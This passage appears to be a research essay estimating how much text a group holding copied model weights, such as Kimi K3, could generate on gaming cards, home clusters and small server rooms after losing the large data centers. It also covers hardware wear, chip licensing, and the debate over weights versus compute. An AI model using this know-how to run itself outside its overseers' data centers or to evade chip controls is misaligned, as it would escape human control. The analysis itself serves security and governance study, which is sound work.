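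Sales data suggest that 132 million is about right. Peddie reports in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026, and forecasts that 193 million will be in use by 2030.

The shares are less reliable for some sizes than for others. In July 2026 Steam's figures showed 16 gigabytes as the most common size, at 25.9 percent. HotHardware doubted this, because the most common cards had 8 or 12 gigabytes. In November the share fell by more than 9 points, to 17 percent, with no matching change in the list of cards. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* suggests that a reporting bug may be responsible. The lower figure is believable, because the share was 8.1 percent in November 2025 and growing by 0.65 points a month, which would have brought it to about 16 percent a year later.

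The 24-gigabyte figure looks sound, since three well-known cards of that size accounted for 1.77 of the 2.20 percentage points in November 2025. The 32-gigabyte figure may be too high, because the RTX 5090, the only common gaming card with that much memory, accounted for 0.34 of the 0.59 percentage points.

In the 861-gigabyte version of K3, each of the 93 layers takes up about 9.3 gigabytes. A card with 8 gigabytes can't hold even one layer, and a card with 12 would have little room left for stored context. Larger cards could form chains over the internet, with each card holding one or more layers.

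| Memory on the card | Number of cards | Layers per card | Cards per chain | Possible chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | 780,000 (250,000 to 1.3 million) | 3 | 31 | 25,000 |
| 24 GB | 3.1 million (1 to 5.1 million) | 2 | 47 | 65,000 |
| 16 GB | 23 million (7 to 38 million) | 1 | 93 | 240,000 |

With a delay of 30 milliseconds between homes and four requests traveling together, each chain would generate about 100 tokens per second in total. The chain's length has little effect on this total, because a longer chain runs each copy more slowly but runs more copies at once.

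The 90,000 chains of 24- and 32-gigabyte cards would therefore generate about 9 million tokens per second. About 5,100 servers with eight B300s each, or 41,000 chips in total, could do the same. That is fewer than half as many chips as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-6 Astra. At the rates assumed earlier for gaming cards and data-center chips, the cards could do nine times as much arithmetic as the servers, but they would spend most of their time waiting for one another.

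The 16-gigabyte cards could in theory add another 24 million tokens per second. But each copy would generate only 0.3 tokens per second, so a 2,000-token answer would take almost two hours. If each computer had a 1 percent chance of disconnecting in any hour, there would be about an 80 percent chance that at least one of the 93 computers would disconnect before the answer was finished.

These figures also assume that every owner takes part. If 1 percent of the people with 24- or 32-gigabyte cards did, or 38,000 gamers, their cards would generate as much text as about 50 B300 servers. The holders could get the same output from one very well-equipped computing center.

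### Computers with a lot of memory

In November 2025, 0.63 percent of the computers in Steam's survey had more than 64 gigabytes of main memory. That would be about 830,000 machines (range 260,000 to 1.4 million). Some of them have 96 gigabytes, so fewer have 128 or more.

Eight computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each could hold the 861-gigabyte K3. With ordinary desktop memory and home internet connections, they would take about half a second to read the weights for each token and about another quarter of a second to pass intermediate values between computers. The group could work on eight requests at once, equivalent to running roughly one copy of the model per computer, each generating about one token per second.

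The survey misses many of the best machines for this purpose. Only 2 percent of the computers in it are Macs, and it probably includes few DGX Sparks because people rarely buy them to play games. Apple and Nvidia don't publish how many large-memory Mac Studios or Sparks they have sold. Every 100,000 Sparks could form 6,250 clusters of sixteen, each running one copy of the full K3 at up to 21 tokens per second, but the owners would have to bring their machines together in one place.

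Far more people could run K3 from a drive, as SQLite Cloud did on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. About 5 percent of the surveyed computers had at least that much memory, and 18 percent had more than a terabyte of free drive space. If the two were unrelated, 0.9 percent of computers, or 1.2 million, would have both. People who buy more memory probably buy bigger drives too, so the real number could be several million. Many of those drives are slower than the one in SQLite Cloud's laptop, so a 2,000-token answer would often take more than an hour.

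### Small server rooms

Manufacturers shipped 8.13 million server processors in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (Peddie, 2026). Most of them probably went to large data centers.

At two processors per server, about 32 million processors a year would supply about 16 million servers. Suppose a tenth of those servers went to offices, hospitals and universities, and one in twenty of that tenth had the 768 gigabytes of memory needed to run a compressed K3. That would be 80,000 suitable machines a year, or 400,000 over five years, each able to run one copy at 3 or 4 tokens per second. Both fractions are guesses, so the five-year total could easily be 100,000 or a million.

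Servers with accelerators matter more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's stock of dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei in H100-equivalents. Each chip's value is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100. By this measure, a server with eight B300s counts as about 20 H100s. Openzeka's test of such a server with 64 users works out to 3.2 copies and 88 written tokens per second for every H100-equivalent.

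By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and 12 to 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The numbers differ because new chips take time to install.

There is no good public figure for how many of these are in small server rooms. A range from 0.2% of the lower total to 2% of the higher total seems reasonable. That is 24,000 to 320,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,200 to 16,000 B300 servers, which could run between 77,000 and a million copies of K3 at 27 tokens per second each.

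### How this compares with large data centers

The table below assumes that everyone with suitable hardware uses it to run K3, and that all the texts are short.

| Hardware | Running copies | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards with 24 or 32 GB | 5 to 26 million | 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 to 15 million |
| Gaming cards with 16 GB | 29 to 150 million | 0.3 | 8 to 40 million |
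| Home computers with more than 64 GB | 260,000 to 1.4 million | About 1 | 0.3 to 1.4 million |
| Servers without accelerators (guess) | 100,000 to 1 million | 3 to 4 | 0.3 to 4 million |
| Accelerators in small server rooms (guess) | 77,000 to 1 million | 27 | 2 to 28 million |
| Large data centers, end of 2025 | 38 to 51 million | 27 | 1.1 to 1.4 billion |

All the hardware outside large data centers could write between 1 and 8 percent as much text as the hardware inside them, although gaming cards might seem to beat the data centers if we count only how many copies of a model each could run. Nearly half of the upper estimate comes from 16-gigabyte cards linked in chains that would constantly break.

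Whoever took over the data centers might not get all of them. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used 1.7 million. OpenAI's share alone could generate about 150 million tokens per second, almost twice the upper estimate for all the hardware outside the data centers.

The holders would gain a lot by keeping even a little of the large-scale hardware. By the same estimates, one percent of the accelerators running at the end of 2025 could generate about 12 million tokens per second, more than the central estimate for all 24- and 32-gigabyte gaming cards combined.

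If the holders of a captured model were limited to small server rooms and could get access to a tenth of them, they might run between 8,000 and 100,000 copies at a useful speed. That is a large number for any one group, but the owner of the data centers could run between 500 and 5,000 copies for every copy the holders ran.

### Who got the memory in 2026

A group that expected to lose the data centers could buy hardware in advance, but in 2026 it would have had to compete for memory chips with the companies building those data centers.

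Apple stopped selling the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio in March. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that by September the price of 32-gigabyte kits of DDR5, the current type of desktop memory, had risen by an average of 363 percent in a year. It also reports that 512 gigabytes of server memory, which had once cost $4,200, was listed at $23,811.

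That was an outside seller's asking price, which may be well above what large buyers pay, but a small group would face that kind of price. At that rate, memory for a 768-gigabyte workstation like the one that ran K3 at about 4 tokens per second would cost almost $36,000, compared with about $6,300 before the shortage. The price of a 4-terabyte drive, which can store two copies of the full K3's weights, also rose, from $390 in 2024 to $1,100.

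Memory makers were promising more of their future output to their biggest customers. Burke and colleagues report that the makers have signed three- to five-year agreements and are committing 50 to 70 percent of their output to between 5 and 16 customers. Samsung has finalized agreements with its five largest data-center customers and plans to put 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into long-term contracts. SanDisk, which makes memory for drives, has committed half of its 2027 output and two-thirds of its 2028 output.

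Sales of finished hardware moved the same way. Peddie (2026) reports in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* that shipments of graphics cards for PCs fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter, while shipments of GPU boards for data centers rose 29 percent. Part of the fall may be a correction, because shipments had risen 10 percent in the previous quarter. Peddie thinks people had rushed to buy expensive cards before prices rose further.

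The shortage also discourages companies from keeping their own servers. Burke and colleagues say that smaller businesses can no longer afford to upgrade them and have to rent from cloud companies instead. Amazon has said that rising hardware costs will lead more customers to consider its cloud. Each company that switches moves some computing capacity from a small server room to a large data center.

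Some evidence suggests the shortage may not be permanent. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that sells to consumers, increased its share of worldwide working-memory revenue by six percentage points in a year, to 10 percent. High prices also give other makers a reason to expand. But the long-term agreements last for years, and Microsoft expects the price of the memory and storage in its Xbox consoles to double again by the fall of 2027.

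Even with the market working normally, data center operators got memory first because they could pay more and make longer commitments. People who had lost the data centers would be in a much weaker position to buy it and would probably have to rely on the machines they already had.

### Running for years without new parts

Small installations don't need much power. The sixteen Sparks use about 48 kilowatt-hours a day, somewhat more than one and a half average American homes use. A server with eight B300s uses about 380 kilowatt-hours a day. If the grid failed, a diesel generator would burn very roughly 14 liters a day for the Sparks and 110 for the server.

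A chain of gaming computers is less energy-efficient than a busy B300 server. If 31 computers averaged 200 watts each, the chain would draw 6.2 kilowatts to write 100 tokens per second, or about 58,000 tokens per kilowatt-hour. The server writes about seven times as many tokens per kilowatt-hour. But each home would supply only 200 watts, which needs no new wiring or cooling.

Large data centers depend on far more electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's method counts only the chips' rated power, and a whole data center draws roughly double that. Anyone holding all the chips would need roughly 20 gigawatts of reliable power, much of it at a limited number of very large sites. The holders' machines would be harder to cut off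 all at once.

Hardware also wears out. Meta published one of the few detailed records of failures in its account of training Llama 3. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times, or about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure was lower.

Suppose the holders have 100 servers with eight accelerators each, and 5 percent of the chips fail permanently each year. After four years, about 650 of the 800 chips would still work. If technicians could move working chips between servers, they could keep 81 servers complete. If they couldn't, only about 19 servers would still have all eight chips working.

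A server with a dead chip may still be useful. Six B300s have 1,728 gigabytes of memory, enough for the full K3 and some stored context, if the holders can adapt the software to use six chips instead of eight. Power supplies, fans and network cards fail too, but replacements are easier to take from other machines. The weights are the easiest to protect, because the holders can keep copies on several drives.

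Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still working. The holders could reasonably plan on a few years of slowly declining capacity. The owner of the data centers would face the same hardware failures but would have many more machines to take parts from, and possibly a supply of new machines.

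### Chips that need a license

Future AI chips might stop working for the holders even if nothing broke. In 2024, researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security, two American think tanks, described ways to build licensing into AI chips to make smuggled ones useless.

In one version, called offline licensing, each chip has a counter and a built-in key for checking digital signatures. The licensor uses a secret key to sign a license that allows one specific chip to do a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new license. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, and nobody can forge a license without the secret key.

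The effect of licensing on the holders would depend on who had that key. If the data centers' new owner controlled it, the accelerators in universities and hospitals would stop working when their licenses expired. A year-long license would give the holders time to do useful work first, but a week-long one would not. If a government or manufacturer on the holders' side still had the key, it could refuse to renew the licenses of the captured data centers. Licensing might hurt the new owner more than the holders, because the new owner would have far more chips that needed licenses.

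Nvidia argued in 2025 that chips should not contain kill switches, partly because hackers could use them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that year, proposed the milder step of checking where exported chips are. Kill switches and location checks are mostly proposed for data-center accelerators, so gaming cards and older servers would probably keep working. But in the estimates above, only the accelerators in small server rooms could run tens of thousands of copies at a good speed outside the large data centers.

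### Better models for the same computer

Home computers aren't gaining memory quickly. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the share of Steam users with 24-gigabyte graphics cards rose only from 2.20 to 2.32 percent, and the share with 32 gigabytes of main memory rose from 37.0 to 37.4 percent. Peddie expects graphics card shipments to fall by 9.1 percent a year through 2028.

By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and expects similar growth in 2026. If the amount of suitable hardware outside the data centers stayed about the same, its share would fall from 1–8 percent to 0.3–3 percent in a year. Epoch AI doubts that spending on data centers can keep growing this fast for many more years, but the data centers would keep their advantage even if growth stopped.

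The models that people can run at home have nevertheless improved quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024.

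Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests, so the gap in real use may be longer than test scores indicate. On DeepSWE, which tests models on long software projects, the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B scored 39 percent and K3 scored 67.5 percent, which also suggests a longer gap.

A more recent comparison, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), tracked the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro at 5 tokens per second or more. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47. Over the same period, the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, and its memory bandwidth rose by only about half.

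| Date | Best model for a 128 GB laptop | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The two big jumps had different causes. gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so it could store more knowledge than the earlier models and still run several times faster. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and fits on the laptop only because antirez compressed most of its experts to about 2 bits per weight. Qwen3.6 27B, which came out two days earlier, scored 46 at just 15 gigabytes, mainly because it was better trained.

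These scores are somewhat too high for a real laptop, because Artificial Analysis tested the full-precision models on servers. The article estimates a loss of one to three points at 4 bits, and slightly more for the compressed DeepSeek model. The list also dips in March 2025, even though the Qwen model from five months earlier was still available and scored higher. It tracks only the best laptop model, so it doesn't update Epoch AI's figure for how far such models trail the frontier. Still, these problems are too small to explain a rise from 10 to 47.

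Waiting would not make a captured model small enough to run on a laptop. Developers with data centers reached a score of 47 by training new models that were better for their size, not by shrinking the 2024 models. The holders couldn't train new models, so their captured model and the best small models they had saved would stay the same size.

If a gaming card could run a model 9 months behind the frontier on the day the data centers were lost, that model would be 21 months behind a year later, assuming the new owner kept training at the same pace. The holders could still benefit from better compression and faster software, which don't require a training cluster. WARP nearly doubled its speed on the same laptop this way. Such improvements could help a lot at first, but 2-bit compression already damages models on long tasks, which leaves limited room for further gains.

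### Larger models and the same amount of memory

While small models were improving, the largest open models were becoming too large for home computers. Kimi K2 had a little over a trillion parameters when Moonshot released it in July 2025. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. The 4-bit files grew from about 0.6 terabytes for Kimi K2 Thinking to 1.56 terabytes for K3. A laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory could hold a little over a fifth of the K2 Thinking files and less than a tenth of the K3 files.

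Two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each could hold all of Kimi K2 Thinking. The full K3 needs at least three, and in practice four because of how the software divides the model. When Apple withdrew the 512-gigabyte version, the next size down had 256 gigabytes, so a group buying new machines would have needed at least six for K3.

Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro the same size as K3. But if the largest models grew at the same rate for another year, they would have almost 8 trillion parameters and occupy about 4.4 terabytes. One such model would nearly fill two B300 servers, leaving little room for stored context. If it were compressed as heavily as the 861-gigabyte version of K3, it would need a chain of almost 90 cards with 32 gigabytes each, compared with 31 for K3.

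A group that copied the best model a year later would get a more capable one, but it might be able to run only about a third as many instances on the same machines. If the group had also saved an older, smaller model, it could run that on the computers that couldn't run the new one.

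## How much work the holders would need from their copies

The number of copies the holders need depends mainly on how many tokens their jobs take. A group with one slow copy of K3 could get a lot done if its jobs were short, but some research projects would keep thousands of copies busy for days.

### From tasks to tokens

K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it generates many more tokens than the answer contains. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a 2025 scenario about the future of AI, assumes that reasoning models generate about eight tokens for every visible one. At that ratio, a 200-word answer takes a little over 2,000 tokens, and a hard question might take ten times as many.

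An estimate of 200,000 output tokens seems reasonable for a medium-sized coding job. DeepSWE's long software tasks take about 150 tool calls each, and the median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions has 444 tokens of output. Multiplying the two gives about 67,000 tokens per task. GPT-5 typically used more, between 100,000 and a million tokens, on software tasks that take people an hour. The four Macs that built a web application in four hours could have generated at most 212,000.

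*KIMI之殇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that complex agent jobs can use several million tokens. That count probably includes input tokens, which add up quickly. For example, 150 requests of 142,000 tokens each would total about 21 million, mostly stored context.

Few published sources count the tokens a model writes during a long research project. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model wrote about a billion tokens while improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

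The table gives the writing time for one copy. A laptop running K3 from its drive generated about 0.3 tokens per second at first, a workstation with 768 gigabytes of memory about 4, and the home clusters of Macs or DGX Sparks about 15. A server with eight B300s can generate about 50 tokens per second for each of a dozen or so users.

| Job | Tokens written | At 0.3 per second | At 4 | At 15 | At 50 |
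|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 2,000 | 1.9 hours | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Hard question | 20,000 | 19 hours | 1.4 hours | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Coding job | 200,000 | 8 days | 14 hours | 3.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Large coding job | 1 million | 39 days | 2.9 days | 19 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Long research project | 1 billion | 106 years | 8 years | 2.1 years | 7.6 months |

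Reading adds to these times. In SemiAnalysis' example of a coding step, the model reads 1,600 new tokens and writes 390, a ratio of about four to one. At that ratio, the 200,000-token job would require reading about 820,000 tokens. The sixteen Sparks could do this in about 20 minutes and the workstation in just under four hours. The laptop, at its early speed of 0.47 tokens per second, would need about 20 days, far longer than it would take to write the output.

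The holders could shorten some jobs by having the model reason less. Moonshot AI launched K3 with its maximum thinking effort as the default and planned to add low- and high-effort modes later. Low effort would probably be good enough for translating a letter, though not for finding a subtle bug.

Moonshot also describes longer jobs, but gives their length in hours. In one, K3 took about two hours to reproduce a result in astrophysics, which Moonshot says would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. It checked more than 20 papers against each other and wrote more than 3,000 lines of code. In another, K3 designed and tested a small chip in a single 48-hour run. If one copy wrote about 100 tokens per second, the first job took roughly 720,000 tokens and the second roughly 17 million. A home cluster at 15 tokens per second would need about 13 hours for the first and 13 days for the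 second. It might finish somewhat sooner, because K3 probably spent part of the original time running programs rather than writing tokens.

Some of these jobs also relied on the internet. For a report on the chip industry, K3 made more than 2,800 web searches and page requests and went through more than 11,000 pages of material. At 500 words a page, that is over 7 million tokens, which the Sparks could read in a little over three hours. But the holders would need to have saved the documents beforehand.

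The *Compute Forecast* estimates that each OpenAI employee used about 800,000 tokens a day for research work in 2024. A home cluster running day and night generates about 1.3 million tokens a day, enough for one or two such employees. The estimate is rough, and researchers now rely on AI much more heavily.

### Two large research projects

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

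OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, found a proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first ones. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 100 years of work by one agent. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

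If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens per second on average, or 410,000 per second together. A home cluster at 15 tokens per second would take about 275 years to write as much as the agents did in the whole run. Matching OpenAI's pace with a model of K3's size would take 230 to 760 servers with eight B300s each, depending on how much text each agent had to keep in its context.

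A large enough group of gamers could do it more slowly. If 10,000 people linked their 32-gigabyte gaming cards in chains of 31, they could run 10,000 copies at about 0.95 tokens per second each. Each agent's share of the writing was about 13 million tokens, which would take five months at that speed. Only about one in 80 owners of such cards would have to take part. But if each computer had a 1 percent chance of disconnecting in any hour, every chain would lose a machine about seven times a day.

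The holders would also need a good enough model. OpenAI used an internal model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and nothing suggests that K3 could have found the proof with the same number of tokens.

OpenAI's agents needed much less work to prove a related result, that the Euler equations can also break down, even with no outside force. These are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, which is less than a hundredth of the agent-hours spent on Navier–Stokes. If they generated tokens at the same average speed, they produced about 740 million. One busy B300 server could generate that many in 5 to 16 days.

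But OpenAI didn't know in advance which problem its agents would solve. It started them on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and several others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result made it look promising, and gave them the Euler proof to build on. Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, more than twice as many as they wrote on Navier–Stokes. A group with one server would have to choose a problem without knowing whether its copies could solve it.

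Anthropic's attack on HAWK is closer to what a small group might attempt. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found an unexpected symmetry in the mathematics behind it. For the smallest version of HAWK, exploiting the symmetry reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

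Anthropic gives no token count for HAWK, but its AES project cost about the same and produced a billion tokens. If HAWK took as many, one B300 server could generate them in one to three weeks, and three to nine servers could generate them in 60 hours.

| Project | Tokens written | One home cluster at 15 tokens per second | One server with eight B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | 740 million (estimate) | 1.6 years | 5 to 16 days |
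| HAWK | 1 billion (estimate) | 2.1 years | 7 to 21 days |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | 275 years | 2.3 to 7.6 years |

With 100 servers, the holders could write as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes agents did in 9 to 28 days.

Several copies working together can also find things that one copy would miss. In the HAWK project, two agents investigated the idea that eventually worked. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it and, after many messages, convinced the first. A group running a single copy could have lost the idea when that copy dismissed it, unless the group restarted the copy from scratch.

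The holders' own time might run out before their tokens did. A researcher sent Mythos only three substantive messages during the three days it took to find the main idea for the AES attack. But two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, partly because they weren't experts in cryptography. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered a key. A small group would do best with problems whose answers a program can test.

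### Which matters more, the weights or the chips?

AI security researchers disagree about how much a thief gains from a model's weights. RAND (2024) treats possession of the weights as what matters. Other writers argue that a thief can't do much with them without a lot of inference compute. Most of these arguments are about thieves in an otherwise normal world, but they also apply to people who have lost the data centers.

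Copying a model saves its holder an enormous amount of work. RAND points out that the weights are the product of a developer's computing power, data and research, and that GPT-4's training alone took thousands of GPU-years and reportedly cost $78 million.

According to RAND, someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture and the compute to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimates that the compute costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a billion tokens would cost less than $5,000, and the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost less than $650,000.

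The strongest models now cost more to use. Willison calculates that OpenAI's 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, or $50 per million tokens. That rate is ten times RAND's figure and would put Navier–Stokes at $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives gave a cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Public prices include the seller's profit, so a thief who rented chips might pay less.

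RAND's argument holds up well for a thief who can rent chips. Many criminal groups could afford $100,000 for a project like HAWK, and almost anyone could afford to run a few coding jobs. But people who have lost the data centers have nowhere to rent from, so they can run only as many copies as their own machines allow.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference matters more than it used to. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that rapidly increasing the compute used to run models would lower the importance of securing their weights. In a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that it would "somewhat" lower it.

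Ord imagines that training compute stays at about the level of GPT-5's while the inference used for each task grows a hundredfold. A thief would save the cost of training, but that would be a small part of the total cost. The same chips could also do only a hundredth as many tasks. A server that could previously run 64 copies would then do less work than one earlier copy did.

Training compute hasn't leveled off in this way. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra's training run its largest ever, so the weights of the newest models reflect much more training than GPT-5's did. Developers have also found uses for huge amounts of inference, as in the Navier–Stokes project. Ord's argument therefore seems right for the largest projects but weaker for everyday work, which a good model can do with a few thousand tokens.

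Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few tasks done. They can use a lot of inference on each task, so more models become good enough to be worth stealing. Ord has in mind criminals looking for information about chemical or biological weapons, but the same reasoning applies to the holders, who need a few difficult problems solved for their own protection. Ord also notes that running models doesn't require the huge centralized sites that training does, which helps people whose servers are scattered across universities and hospitals.

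*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post, similarly argues that terrorists who stole an expensive model would struggle to get much output from it, and that a country with more chips could still outcompete a government that stole one. But it also argues that models that rely on inference are likely to be smaller, which would make them easier to steal. A smaller model would also fit on more of the holders' machines.

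Some researchers consider both securing weights and limiting access to chips important. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of RAND, who also contributed to RAND's 2024 report, and the historian Chris Miller discuss what the growth of inference means for limits on chip exports and how companies can secure their weights. The two policies reinforce each other, because a thief with fewer chips gets less use out of stolen weights.

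AI 2027 describes what might happen if a thief had a lot of compute, but less than its rival. In this fictional scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model made by the American company OpenBrain. By August 2027, the Chinese project, DeepCent, has trained the stolen model further and has 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with OpenBrain's 20 percent. DeepCent is only about two months behind, but it progresses half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has less compute.

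The scenario shows that the two views are compatible, though it can't show that either is right, because its events are invented. In it, the theft brings DeepCent close to the lead, but the shortage of chips stops it from catching up. The holders would be far worse off than DeepCent, which has half as much compute as its main rival and can train new models. They might run one copy for every 500 to 5,000 that the data centers' owner runs.

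*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights may also reveal some of the methods that produced them. A project like DeepCent could use those methods in its own training runs, but they would be of little use to people who can't train a large model.

### Good models and too few chips

Chinese AI companies give a real example of what happens when someone has a very good model but not enough machines to run it.

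Moonshot's cluster was close to its limit within 48 hours of K3's launch, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). The company paused new subscriptions and reserved its computing power for existing customers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) presents this as a sign of China's wider difficulties in getting AI chips.

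The shortage continued. After Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, some customers paying 199 yuan a month complained that a few complex jobs had nearly used up their allowance, Huxiu reported. A developer who tested two more expensive subscriptions found that the old plan had provided 1.94 times as much usage as the new one, though this was only one person's test. In November, users of DeepSeek, another Chinese company, began hitting limits on its website and app, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026).

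Huxiu reports that China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. The June figure is around 350,000 tokens a day per person.

These companies mostly ran short of capacity for additional customers. The model worked just as well for the people who could still use it, and the shortage didn't prevent Moonshot from developing K3.1 Pro. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency instead, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026).

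This is fairly encouraging for the holders, who would have no customers to serve and could save their copies for the most important jobs. They would still have to ration them, as Moonshot did. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Moonshot had enough chips to train K3. Huxiu also says running models for customers competes with research for the same chips, so the shortage may have slowed Moonshot's later work in ways outsiders can't see.

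Moonshot also got around its shortage by releasing K3's weights, which, as Krywko explains, let other companies run the model on their own computers. The holders could do something similar by giving copies to every friendly university or company with a suitable server. This would put to use machines that the original group couldn't reach, though it wouldn't create any new hardware.

### Jobs for one copy and jobs for thousands

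Many useful jobs need only one copy, as long as it is reasonably fast. A home cluster running at 15 tokens per second can answer about 650 short questions a day, and the workstation, at 4 tokens per second, can answer about 170. A clinic or a small town's emergency committee might never need more than that.

For example, a technician fixing a water pump might ask 20 questions, each depending on the result of the last test. The home cluster would take about two minutes per answer, or 44 minutes in all, and the technician could check the pump in the meantime. The workstation would take almost three hours in all. The laptop, at 0.3 tokens per second, would take a day and a half, so a smaller and faster model would be the better choice for a conversation like this.

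Speed matters even less for translation, because nobody has to wait for it. A 60,000-word manual is about 80,000 tokens. If the model does little reasoning, the home cluster can translate it in about an hour and a half and the workstation can do it overnight.

Planning may need more time, but not many copies. At 15 tokens per second, a copy could write a million tokens of reasoning about how to distribute a region's fuel in about 19 hours. A few more copies could check the plan for mistakes or work out alternatives. The holders wouldn't have time to read most of the plans that a thousand more would produce.

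With one B300 server, the holders could serve a much larger community. At its top speed with short texts, the server could answer about 76,000 short questions a day, more than one for every resident of a city of 70,000. Most people would ask in the daytime, so waits would be longer then.

Watching many things at once takes more compute. Suppose the holders want K3 to protect 1,000 computers by checking each one's activity every ten minutes, and each check takes as much reading and writing as a coding step. The copies would have to write about 650 tokens per second, day and night. That is about the output of 43 home clusters, or slightly more than the output of one B300 server running coding agents.

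The holders could greatly reduce the work they need from K3 by having ordinary security software watch the computers and calling on K3 only when something looked unusual. If that happened in 1 percent of checks, a single home cluster could keep up on average. It would fall behind during an attack, when many computers triggered alarms at once.

| Use | Tokens written | Hardware that could handle it |
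|---|---|---|
| Advice, 100 short questions a day | 200,000 a day | One workstation |
| Translating a 60,000-word manual | 80,000 | One workstation, overnight |
| Repair, 20 questions in a row | 40,000 | One home cluster |
| A detailed plan | 1 million | One home cluster, in 19 hours |
| Ten medium-sized coding jobs a day | 2 million a day | Two home clusters |
| Checking 1,000 computers every ten minutes | 56 million a day | One or two B300 servers |
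| A research project like HAWK | 1 billion | One B300 server, in one to three weeks |
| A research project like Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | 100 B300 servers, in 9 to 28 days |

These times leave out reading, and a heavily compressed K3 might fail more often at the longer jobs.

### When an opponent's copies matter

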